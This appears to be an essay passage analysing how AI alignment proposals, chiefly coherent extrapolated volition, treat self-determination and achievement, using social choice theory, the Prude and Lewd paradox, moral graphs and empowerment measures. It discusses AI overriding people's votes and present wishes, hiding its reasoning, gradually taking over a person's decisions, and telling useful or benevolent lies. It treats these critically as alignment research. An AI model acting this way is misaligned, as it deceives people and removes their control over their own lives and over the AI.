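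Mathison also thinks that missing a goal by a long way is usually worse than missing it narrowly, but that a very near miss can be worse still. Gary Robbins missed the 60-hour limit by six seconds in a race of over a hundred miles. Mathison asks us to imagine a climber who turns back in a snowstorm and never learns how far he got, and judges it worse if he was 50 feet from the summit than if he was halfway up. I am not sure about this, because it is hard to imagine the climber without also imagining how he would feel if he found out.

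Whether failure is bad can change what we should advise people to attempt. Suppose a project has a 30 per cent chance of success, and success is worth 10. If failure is worth 0, the expected value of trying is 3. If failure is worth –5, the expected value is –0.5, and the person would do better not to try. A procedure that slightly overestimated how bad failure is could therefore steer people away from nearly everything difficult.

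Some attempts may have no overall score. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* defends the possibility that an option with one good and one bad feature is neither positive, negative, nor even roughly neutral overall. A magnificent attempt that ends in ruin might be an example.

### A workshop or a playground

Different people may value different things without anyone being mistaken. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, argues that this could be true even if value is out in the world for us to discover, because our bodies and histories equip us to appreciate different parts of it. Ruth's neighbours could therefore be well informed and still not share her love of joinery. A procedure for combining what they and Ruth want would then have to combine wants that still differ.

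In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how to do this. It has three assumptions:

- Each person ranks all gambles over outcomes in a consistent way, which makes it possible to give her a utility for each outcome such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility, weighted by probability.
- The social ranking of gambles is consistent in the same way.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the social ranking is indifferent too, and if some people prefer one gamble and nobody prefers the other, it favours the one they prefer.

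The social ranking must therefore order options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The third assumption implies that the social value of a gamble depends only on each person's expected utility from it. Both the social value and these expected utilities are averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by the same probabilities, and only a weighted sum preserves this relationship for every gamble.

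The theorem doesn't require an additive index within each person's life, so Ruth's utility could reflect that she values houses only when she has earned them. But the first assumption requires her to rank every pair of options. If she really can't rank the firm and the cathedral job, the theorem doesn't apply to her.

Harsanyi's assumptions also leave the weights open. Suppose Ruth's street has money for either a workshop, where residents could make things, or a playground. Ruth, Omar and Lena each use a scale from 0, the worst life they can imagine, to 10, the best, and all three count equally.

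| | Workshop | Playground |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 8 | 2 |
| Omar | 3 | 5 |
| Lena | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 15 | 14 |

The workshop has the higher total. Suppose Ruth then reflects further, learns what a great joiner's life is like, and can imagine a life twice as far above the worst as her old best. Her new scale still runs from 0 to 10, so her old 10 becomes a 5, the workshop falls to 4 and the playground to 1. The totals are now 11 for the workshop and 13 for the playground, so the playground ranks higher.

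Ruth still prefers the workshop, and her choices between gambles over the old outcomes are unchanged. We could double her weight to restore the original result, but only if we had reason to think a point on her new scale was worth twice as much as a point on Omar's. Idealised reflection makes this problem hard to avoid, because it is supposed to widen what people can imagine and may do so more for some people than for others.

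### Arrow's theorem

In the 1930s, many economists came to think that nobody could have such grounds. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, quotes Lionel Robbins's claim that "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". If Robbins was right, we can learn how Ruth and Omar each rank the options but not whose preference is stronger.

Kenneth Arrow proved that this isn't enough information for a satisfactory social ranking. Given at least two people and at least three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

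- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks that option higher.
- Its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- It doesn't simply follow one person's ranking.

Majority voting, for instance, can break the first condition. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A.

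Harsanyi's sum doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because it uses information that Arrow excluded. In the first version of the example, the workshop won because Ruth's preference for it was stronger than her neighbours' combined preference for the playground. Knowing how strong each preference is on its owner's private scale isn't enough, since we could stretch each scale separately. But if we can compare strengths across people, Arrow's theorem no longer applies. A rough comparison is sometimes enough. If one plan would make Ruth lose her home and give Omar a slightly nicer bench, we don't need to know exactly how their utility scales compare.

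### Two readers and one book

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) found a difficulty in giving people a say over their own lives that comparing strengths doesn't solve. His example concerns two men, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of a book, which Econlib identifies as *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
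|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book himself than expose Lewd to it. As Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains, Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. The paradox takes three steps:

1. "Nobody reads it" and "Prude reads it" differ only in what Prude reads. That is his own business, and he prefers not to read it, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
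2. "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what Lewd reads. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so it ranks higher.

The ranking is now circular, so each of the three options ranks below another. Sen proved more generally that no rule can work for every set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences like the one in step 3, and give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each. We could add up the two men's utilities and get a definite winner, but that would override somebody's final say or a preference that both men share.

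Robert Nozick replied that rights limit the options to which a social ranking is applied, and aren't part of the ranking itself. Once Prude decides not to read the book and Lewd decides to read it, only one outcome is left. This protects self-determination, but both men would prefer the outcome in which Prude reads and Lewd doesn't. They could sign a contract to bring that about, and signing it would itself be an exercise of their rights. But once Lewd had given up the book, Prude would want to put it down, so someone would have to make him keep reading.

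A second reply is that Sen misdescribed rights. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, explain that he treated a right as power over outcomes. On this account, if two outcomes differ only in someone's private affairs and she prefers the first, society mustn't choose the second while the first is available. Suppose Ruth wants her van to be a different colour from her rival's. Each has a right to paint their own van, but neither has a right that the colours differ or that they match. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) therefore proposed describing rights as a game form, which lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination of actions. People's rights are then respected whatever the outcome, as long as everyone stays within the rules.

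I think this better describes what people want when they want to run their own lives. But it doesn't remove the conflict, because Prude and Lewd can each act within their rights and still reach an outcome that both rank below another. Adopting a different conception of freedom doesn't necessarily remove it either. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, found a version of the paradox in Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom.

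We could instead ignore preferences about other people's lives. We would then count only Prude's preference not to read the book and Lewd's preference to read it, so Lewd would read it and both preferences would be satisfied. Prude might also lose his objection to Lewd's reading under idealised reflection, if he objects only because he wrongly believes that novels ruin people.

If we ignored every preference of this kind, however, we would also ignore a mother's wish for her son to flourish, a daughter's wish that her own father teach her to swim, and the wish that everyone should run their own lives, which is mostly a preference about other people. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, suggests that the paradox should affect how we interpret preference and unanimity when people's lives are interdependent. We might, for example, give less weight to a unanimous preference when the two people hold it for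 such different reasons.

### When someone has to lose

An achievement is positional if it consists in doing better than other people. For example, if eight equally good runners all want to win the same race and all train harder, their times will improve but still only one of them can win.

Suppose that winning a race is worth 10 to the winner and losing is worth –2 to each of the seven others. The race then has a total value of –4, and we should apparently cancel it. If losing is worth 0, the total is 10. Whether we should hold contests can therefore depend on whether failure has negative value. On Mathison's account, these losses needn't be bad, because the runners were competent and winning was difficult. Someone who comes second in a strong field has also achieved something, even if she wanted only to win. And people freely enter races they will probably lose, which is some evidence that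 they think the races are worth entering despite the risk of losing, though they may just overrate their chances.

Sharing out the wins cannot solve the problem, because a winner's achievement depends on the other runners trying to beat her. If the runners took turns coming first while the other seven slowed down, each would get a medal, but none would have beaten anyone who was trying.

Organisers can let more people win by adding age groups and local leagues. That is enough for someone who wants to win something, but not for someone who wants to be the fastest in the world. Other goals don't require extra categories, since all eight could run a marathon in under three hours on the same day. Achievement could therefore pass the agreement test when it is non-positional but fail when it is positional, and a procedure that recorded only that everyone valued achievement would miss this difference.

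### What pleasure has in common with them

If only pleasure mattered, we would still need a way to compare Ruth's pleasure with Omar's. Stretching her scale could change which option had the highest total, just as it did with the workshop. If we could learn only how each person's pleasures ranked, Arrow's theorem would apply to those rankings too. Options might also be incommensurable. Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang suggests that such differences could prevent comparison even if there is only one kind of value. A hedonist could avoid this problem by denying that quality matters.

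These problems may still be worse for achievement than for pleasure. Two people's pleasures at least seem to differ in intensity, even if we can't measure the difference. But if Hirji is right that there is often no answer to who has achieved more, better measurement wouldn't help in those cases.

Pleasure avoids the problem with the four houses, because for a hedonist a given amount of pleasure is worth the same whether a person earned it or was given it. Pleasure also isn't positional in itself. Although only one runner can win a race, the losers could all be as happy as the winner, and a pill might make them so.

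Sen's paradox also requires that at least two people each have the final say over something in their own lives. A hedonist can treat that requirement as a useful rule and set it aside whenever doing so would produce more pleasure. People who want self-determination for its own sake can't set it aside so easily. A machine that read minds perfectly might supply the common scale that Harsanyi's sum requires, but it wouldn't settle whether Prude's say over what he reads should give way to what he and Lewd both prefer.

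## How coherent extrapolated volition treats goods that are hard to specify

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) avoids some of these problems because the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wants agree, so it wouldn't need a complete ranking of outcomes. If Ruth can't rank the firm and the cathedral job, or her street can't agree about the playground, the AI can leave those questions alone. CEV is also meant to work without definitions of self-determination or achievement, because the AI would learn from people what they care about, including things they can't put into words.

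### Four changes to a person

In Yudkowsky's definition, the extrapolation changes each person in four ways. They know more, such as which box holds a diamond they want. They think faster and better, so someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way, as they could after another week's thought. They become more the person they wish they were. They have also grown up farther together with everyone else, because a forecast of what people would think in isolation would leave out the influences that make them kinder.

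In the paper's example of the third change, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says he wants to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If he did, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky wouldn't count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.

That seems right about Steve, but the same clause could bias the result towards achievement. Many people wish they worked harder, so their extrapolated selves would. Hard-working people tend to want difficult projects, so achievement might do well only because people already admire hard work. The fourth clause could weaken self-determination. Growing up farther with other people could teach Ruth to respect her neighbours' independence, or it could make her as deferential as Agnes, whose whole town taught her to put her husband first. As a partial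 safeguard, the extrapolation should include only the desires a person would want it to include, so Ruth could have it ignore her wish to impress her father.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, which he admitted were ad hoc. One is spread, or unpredictability. If small accidents decide whether the extrapolated Ruth prefers the firm or the cathedral, the AI should keep both jobs open and wait for her decision. Another is muddle, or self-contradiction, as when a man wouldn't want a banana if he got one tomorrow but would complain if he didn't. Ruth would be muddled about running her own life if she would resent an adviser for stopping her from signing a bad lease and also for letting her sign it.

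Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated want to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the want seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find the want incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should extrapolate only a short distance from what someone currently wants, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard his friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should let him decide. But if a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous and then kills him by granting it, Yudkowsky thinks the genie has more or less murdered him. A superhuman AI should therefore sometimes act on what Fred would want after changes he hasn't undergone, even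 when he protests.

### How much agreement is enough

The AI would find more agreement when more people want something, when they want it more strongly or from a more settled philosophy, and when their wants are clearer and more predictable. It would find less when people actively disagree. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent. Suppose 60 per cent would vaguely like an AI to assign everyone a job, but expect to hate the job it gives them, while 10 per cent are determined to choose their own work. The 10 per cent could prevent the scheme. The paper gives no formula for this, and any formula would have to compare how strongly different people want things, which was already hard with a workshop and a playground.

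Under coherent extrapolated volition, it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Steering towards a future takes more agreement the more specific that future is, while much weaker agreement is enough to rule out a narrow set of bad futures. As our future selves become more remote, their instructions also lose more force than their warnings do. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

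Within two days, Yudkowsky changed his mind about the status of the rules on agreement and influence, and he left both versions in the paper. He meant CEV to be an initial dynamic, a starting procedure that asks what humanity would want in its place, and he had been confusing this with a description of a nice place to live. If the starting procedure required wide agreement before any change, people might never agree enough to replace a bad rule with a better one. So he reclassified the rules as arrangements that humanity might adopt later, and allowed them in the starting procedure only if they didn't obstruct its replacement. This means the AI might not start with the low threshold for warnings, even if people are counting on that rule to protect self-determination.

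### Ruth's wants in the procedure

If the rules hold, self-determination does fairly well, because people can ask for it as a prohibition. A ban on choosing another adult's work for her excludes a fairly narrow set of futures, and founders, cathedral carvers and even novices could support it. A requirement that everyone make their own important decisions would need far more agreement, and a novice who wanted to vow obedience would oppose it.

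Achievement is harder to express as either an instruction or a ban. An instruction would have to specify how difficult the work should be, whether it should serve a need, and whether beating other people counts, and extrapolated people could easily disagree about all of this. A ban on doing for people what they could do for themselves would rule out a huge range of futures, including one in which a machine cures the disease that the medical researcher has been studying for ten years, and she wouldn't want that ban herself. A narrower rule, that nobody may stop people from doing difficult things, would win agreement easily but protect very little. Ruth would be free to go on fitting kitchens, but a machine could still fit better ones in her town overnight for free.

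CEV offers an answer to the problem of the kit houses. Yudkowsky points out that when people imagine an awful outcome of his proposal and recoil from it, their reaction is part of what the AI would extrapolate. If the woman with the plot saw a village of people assembling foolproof kits, she would presumably object that this wasn't what she meant by building a house, which would give the AI reason not to supply them. No designer has to foresee the kits or choose a proxy. But the AI must still predict her reaction, and if its model of her were slightly wrong about why she values building, it might supply kits that are slightly harder to assemble.

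### Who is in charge

Self-determination is something people may or may not turn out to want, but it is also one of the design's aims, under the heading "Keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny". The programmers deserve no bigger vote than anyone else. They may switch the AI off until a final point, but they mustn't steer it once it is running. Yudkowsky expects people's direct votes to replace this arrangement once they are wise enough for their decisions to match their extrapolated wants.

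The aim of keeping humanity in charge can conflict with the output of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Suppose that nearly everyone, after reflection, would want a machine to make all important decisions permanently. An AI that obeyed would give humanity what it wanted but end its control, while designers who forbade this result would be overruling humanity to keep it in charge. Yudkowsky counts it as an advantage of CEV that humanity never turns its destiny over to an external god, but he also thinks fixing the outcome in advance would make the process a farce.

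A conflict with what people want now is more likely. The extrapolation gives some weight to a person's immediate decision, but may override it if her future self would be horrified by it. Voters could therefore reject a policy and get it anyway because they would have accepted it had they been wiser. The procedure also determines when they are wise enough for their votes to count in full. Even if it predicted their wishes perfectly, they would be like a ward whose guardian decides when she comes of age.

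Humankind can also be in charge while Ruth isn't, just as a village assembly can win independence and then forbid people to build their own houses. Christian Rovner, who called himself a pure libertarian, told Yudkowsky he was troubled that CEV could let a majority coerce individuals. Yudkowsky asked how an AI could know which rights were inalienable except by consulting people, and whether Rovner would want a minority's idea of such a right to have power over him. Rovner answered that he wanted people to have power only over themselves, and that libertarians don't impose their will on others. Yudkowsky replied that Rovner should go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. But Yudkowsky admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion.

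Yudkowsky accepts that risk because a collective procedure can turn itself into an individual one. If the AI gave each person a protected sphere from the start, nobody could later correct the designers' mistakes in drawing the spheres. For example, an infant's own extrapolated wishes might not include becoming a human adult. This is a good reason not to fix the boundaries too early, but the collective procedure frees individuals only if the majority chooses to free them, and a majority that likes running other people's lives may not. Yudkowsky guesses that humanity would adopt a bill of rights, but he won't write one himself because he expects he would get at least three rights in ten wrong.

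### A gift from outside

Samantha Atkins raised a similar worry about achievement. Even if the AI saved humanity, the solution would be an alien gift, and people wouldn't have grown into solving their own problems. Yudkowsky replied that CEV would give humanity a breathing space in which to grow up. He added that because the programmers and donors are human and intend the AI to fix things, humanity would, in a very abstract way, be solving its own problems.

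The second reply is weak. On Bradford's account, a person achieves something only if their competent work produces it, and even AlphaGo's programmers didn't choose its moves. A few hundred people might deserve some credit for building the AI, but the other eight billion would have achieved little or nothing through it.

People who value self-determination and achievement should still accept an AI's help in an emergency, because they can pursue achievements of their own once they are safe. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want the AI to give civilisation emergency first aid, without doing humanity's work for it or deciding its future. He also imagines the AI setting a few background rules, simple enough for people to learn, and leaving the details of individual lives alone. That would leave people plenty to achieve, but he is guessing what they would want, and the starting procedure of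 coherent extrapolated volition does not guarantee this outcome.

Protecting achievement could also reduce self-determination. Yudkowsky thinks the AI shouldn't argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies rather than look up the answers. People would still have philosophy to do, but they couldn't check the reasoning of an AI that was overruling their votes.

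### A parliament with fanatics in it

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, presents CEV as far too difficult for a first attempt and recommends that a project first build a limited AI that only carries out particular tasks, then consider CEV for its second. A CEV system should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would want to avoid, but leave pizza toppings alone, since people might not agree on the best ones. It can even help a man with circular preferences, who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions, by letting him choose his own topping and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

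This version gives influence to minorities with strong preferences by using Nick Bostrom's model of an imaginary parliament, in which delegates bargain over what to do. A delegate can use most of her influence on the question she cares about most, so a small group who cared intensely about animals could protect them from an indifferent majority. A small group who cared intensely about running their own lives could presumably protect their freedom to do so in the same way.

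Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) describes how bargaining among delegates could go terribly wrong. The delegates must bargain as if a lottery will settle the vote, so even a tiny faction has some chance of getting its way. A few fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible could offer to accept a lesser punishment in return for votes, and the other delegates would agree if they feared the lottery enough. Yudkowsky concedes the point in a 2023 note on Arbital, using an example in which 1 per cent of people want a hell for the rest, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, refusing to bargain gives the others a 99 per cent chance of 1 and a 1 per cent chance of –100, which averages –0.01. They would do better to let the fanatics have all the world's resources in exchange for no hell.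 Idealised reflection might remove most fanatics' hatred, but a few in a population of billions could be enough if the AI can think of a sufficiently terrible threat.

Measuring strength differently doesn't necessarily help. In a later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg considers an AI that adds up everyone's utilities after rescaling them to have the same variance, so that nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers. Bob gives one outcome the highest possible utility and every other outcome the lowest. With a million outcomes, rescaling leaves a gap of about 1,000 standard deviations between Bob's favourite and the rest. Someone who spreads her utilities evenly has a gap of only about 3.5 between her best and worst outcomes. Bob can therefore outvote more than 280 such people, and with enough outcomes he can outvote everyone.

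The underlying problem, Cederborg argues, is that in a group of billions Ruth has practically no influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. He proposes that the AI ignore a preference about her unless it expresses concern for her well-being or she would approve of counting it. This would exclude the fanatics' preferences, but the exception for concern would admit those of meddling relatives. Ruth's father could sincerely want her to keep her safe job for her own good, and so could a billion strangers. Without the exception, the rule would protect self-determination better, but it would also exclude a mother's hopes for a son who resents them.

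### Without a common goal

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) object to searching for a common goal at all. As they read it, CEV implies that every moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, too little time or computing power to think, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. Following the political philosopher Michael Walzer, they deny that cultures build their moralities on a shared human core. People feel the local parts of their morality as strongly as the parts that other cultures share, and don't easily tell the two apart. Societies still hold together because they have laws, courts and customs for dealing with conflict.

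This is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who accepts that humanity may want nothing in common and says the AI should stop if so. People can also agree on a method while expecting different answers. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree to settle it by experiment. But both scientists believe the electron has a mass to find, while Leibo and colleagues doubt that people from different cultures are looking for the same thing.

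Leibo and colleagues' approach suits many conflicts over self-determination. Two neighbours who share a lane don't need the same values, or wiser selves, to agree on who parks where. The approach is worse at identifying people who have too little self-determination. Agnes's town, for example, has strong customs and little open conflict. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that customs can be unjust, and cite research showing that people ask women to do unrewarding tasks more often than they ask men, and that women agree more often.

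*Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), a workshop paper, argues that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws. Kazeev and Phan worry that people might agree on something bad. They call CEV "volitional all the way down", because its final standard is still what people would want. If idealised humanity approved of some benevolent deception, a CEV system would deceive people. They would instead require an AI to aim at competence, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever the extrapolation concluded. They argue that almost any goal depends on these, and that researchers can check them against something other than human approval. Beyond these requirements, they think an AI should adapt to people's different values.

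The floor's honesty rule gives self-determination some protection, because it stops the AI from misleading people when they decide. An AI judged only by results would learn to tell useful lies, such as exaggerating a runner's prospects so that she trains for a marathon. Otherwise self-determination is optional. Kazeev and Phan note that one could judge educational advice by later earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and they leave the choice to the user's own goal. Achievement has even less protection. They would judge a business plan by whether it produces a business, so a machine that ran Ruth's firm for her, honestly and legally, would score very well.

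### Five ways to handle a good that resists definition

Designers who can't define a good could list it anyway, extrapolate it, leave the choice to people, protect it with a veto, or accept an incomplete ranking. Coherent extrapolated volition combines several of these approaches.

A list of values is the easiest specification to write and inspect. But Yudkowsky thinks that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and that designers who copied ten of them would get those ten slightly wrong and lose the rest. Arbital mentions the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which has more than 25 entries and is still incomplete. The list includes freedom, but its closest entries to achievement are power and experiences of achievement, and an experience machine could supply those experiences without the person achieving anything.

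Extrapolation can find goods that nobody thought to list, but its results are hard to check. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000, and thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If an AI reported that reflective people no longer cared about running their own lives, we might recoil too, and we might not know whether the mistake was ours or the extrapolation's. He suggests that a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, could answer only yes or no to the result, but the judge would face the same difficulty. Designers must also choose the procedure themselves. In comments on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that they can't ask an AI how to treat people who disagree about how to handle disagreement, because an AI that could answer would already have some rule for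 handling it.

If designers leave the choice to people, each person can pursue whatever she means by achievement. This fails when people act on false beliefs, as Fred does, or when somebody has designed the options to exploit them. Kazeev and Phan give the examples of passive scrolling and late-night videos, which people choose in the moment over things they say they value. It also fails for goods that nobody can secure alone. Ruth can decide to fit kitchens, but she doesn't control whether her neighbours will need a kitchen fitter.

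A veto suits goods that people recognise only when they are about to lose them. Arbital describes one in case most people turn out to be selfish enough to allow something like the enslavement of artificial minds. The extrapolated volition of everyone who contributed to the project would vote yes or no on the result. If the vote was no, the AI would try again, leaving out any part of a person that would disregard others if it had unchecked power. After a second no, it would shut down.

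A veto might prevent a catastrophe, though it gives the contributors a power nobody else has. It is also poor at stopping gradual losses. An AI might take over Ruth's pricing, then her ordering, then her designs, and each step could come as a relief. She would have no reason to veto any of them, and after ten years she might own a firm in which she decided nothing.

An incomplete ranking leaves several acceptable futures open, which fits Chang's idea that Ruth can commit herself to either job when neither is better. But some choices have to be settled. If two people want different juices and you can bring only one, Arbital recommends a juice they both like or, failing that, one that the first likes and the second can tolerate, with a coin toss to decide whose preference comes first. That is fair enough for juice, but it would be an odd way to decide whether a machine should publish the answers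 to every open problem in mathematics. Publishing them would mean that nobody could be the first to solve those problems, while withholding them would deprive people of whatever benefits the answers would have brought.

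## Trials of value elicitation and measures of human agency

Researchers cannot yet try out coherent extrapolated volition, which needs a superhuman AI, but they can interview people about what they value and combine the answers. They can also look for a measurable proxy for self-determination and test how current AI systems affect it.

### A graph of wiser values

A moral graph maps people's values, with arrows from one value to another that people judge wiser. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built one with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes.

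Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might put to ChatGPT: one about a Christian girl considering an abortion, one about a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and one about what weapons the rioters used on 6 January 2021. A GPT-4 chatbot then asked what ChatGPT should consider when replying. If a participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot could ask about a choice she had made, or about somebody she admired and what that person would pay attention to. The chatbot used her answers to write a "values card", a title with a short list of things to attend to, which she could correct.

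The cards are supposed to leave out anything that matters only as a means to something else, such as whether a restaurant is open when someone is choosing where to meet a close friend. The interview is therefore a rough version of the endorsement test, though it relies on people knowing which of their wants are instrumental.

Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something else. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the character had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the old value was linked to the new one by an arrow. PageRank, an algorithm designed for ranking web pages, then identified the leading values for each kind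 of situation. Support accumulates along the arrows, so a vote for A over B also helps D if people think D is wiser than A.

The resulting graph had 85 distinct values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their card was placed fairly between its neighbours. On the homework question, participants thought it wiser to ignite curiosity than to instil discipline, but they ranked neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment above the other.

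On the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common card among women who told the chatbot they had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, the card rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise can be found with this method without anyone appointing experts. The evidence is thin, because only 22 per cent of the 60 conversations with these women produced the card. The card also concerns how a chatbot should treat someone else, not how much a person wants to run her own life.

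### Fifteen minutes of thought

The moral graph resembles idealised reflection in one useful way, because it records people's judgements about changes of mind and not just their present opinions. But participants received no briefing on abortion or child-rearing, and had no time to live with a new value before judging it. They also judged stories that GPT-4 had written to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could sway people. Researchers could test this by writing an equally appealing story about the reverse change and seeing how many participants approved of that too.

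In one story, the narrator wears himself out with routines until a conversation about astronomy shows him that curiosity motivates him better than discipline. Before writing it, GPT-4 had to identify what both values were about, and it generated "a sense of achievement and personal growth". In the story, that sense of achievement is the goal, and the only question is how best to reach it. A reader could approve the move to curiosity without considering whether achievement, or the feeling of it, has final value.

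The interviews can also lose part of what a participant values. One participant began by calling abortion murder, and the chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", on which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. She objected that this was right only for Christians, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in a false religion would violate her own faith. The chatbot assured her that the card wouldn't guide conversations with everyone. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her and submitted the card. The card left out her restriction to Christians, so most other believers could share it. This omission makes agreement easier to find, but the card fails the representation test.

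Klingefjord and colleagues prefer their approach to coherent extrapolated volition because anyone can inspect a moral graph and trace a winning value back to the people who supplied it. That is a considerable advantage over an AI whose reasoning nobody can check. They also hope that a superintelligent AI could add new values and arrows, which humans would then approve or reject. People would have to look at where the arrows lead, not only at the next one, as with the chain of improved Ruths who each approve the next change. When they published, Klingefjord and colleagues were training a model on a larger graph and didn't yet know whether users would like it.

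### Two bits of control

Another approach avoids asking people about their values at all. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of control that they called empowerment. It is the largest possible mutual information between what an agent does and the state of the world some steps later. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another:

I(action; outcome) = H(outcome) − H(outcome | action)

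Here H stands for uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty that a single yes-or-no question removes when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose Ruth can place any of four orders for timber, and each reliably brings a different wood: oak, ash, beech or elm. If she places the orders equally often, somebody who hasn't seen the order needs two yes-or-no questions to find out which wood is coming, while somebody who has seen it needs none. The mutual information between order and delivery is therefore 2 − 0 = 2 bits. No other pattern of ordering would give more, so this is her empowerment. If the supplier instead ignores her order and sends a wood at random, all four still arrive equally often, but seeing the order no longer helps predict the delivery. Her empowerment, which measures control rather than variety, is then 2 − 2 = 0.

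Empowerment doesn't distinguish what Ruth cares about from what she doesn't. If all four orders bring the same oak, each in a different-coloured crate that she throws away, her empowerment over the delivery is still two bits. Choosing among forty colours of front door gives her about 5.3 bits, while choosing between starting her firm and restoring the cathedral stalls gives her only one.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), which studies AI agents' control over their own surroundings, adapts a theorem that partly justifies the measure. Under certain assumptions, an agent's empowerment sets a lower limit on its average performance across all the goals it might have. One assumption is that rewards are spread uniformly over the possible states, so that before we learn anything about Ruth, the colour of the crate is as likely to matter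 to her as the wood. This may be a sensible starting point for a helper who knows nothing about her, but it is a poor one for a procedure meant to find out what she values.

### An assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used this idea to train assistants that suggest code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then spend time fixing the part based on a wrong guess about what they wanted. An empowering assistant should write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

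The method needs no information about the programmer's goals. It takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the next stretch of text is. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold. The reasoning relies on a variant of empowerment called effective empowerment, which is based on what the programmer tends to do rather than everything she could do. Effective empowerment can't exceed the uncertainty about her next action, so if everyone knows what she will type, typing it gives her hardly any empowerment.

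In simulations, a language model playing the human programmer solved nearly three times as many difficult problems, on average, with the new assistants as with assistants trained by ordinary imitation. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people try the new assistant and a rival for 15 minutes each. Seventy-eight per cent said they would enjoy using the new one more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with the rival's 333, and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of the new assistant's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the rival's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from the new one.

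These results suggest that some people prefer an assistant that interferes less. They don't establish that anyone had more control over the finished program, since the human study measured preferences, acceptances and deletions. All the problems came from programming competitions, where the goal is fixed in advance.

Predictability is also an unreliable guide to which choices matter. If Ruth always refuses to use a varnish that poisons the fitter, her choice is fully predictable, so her effective empowerment is zero. Yet refusing may express her judgement better than any of her other choices that week. As models get better at predicting her, fewer of her decisions will count as uncertain, and an assistant trained this way could end up correctly predicting nearly all of them and making them for her.

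### Six kinds of reply

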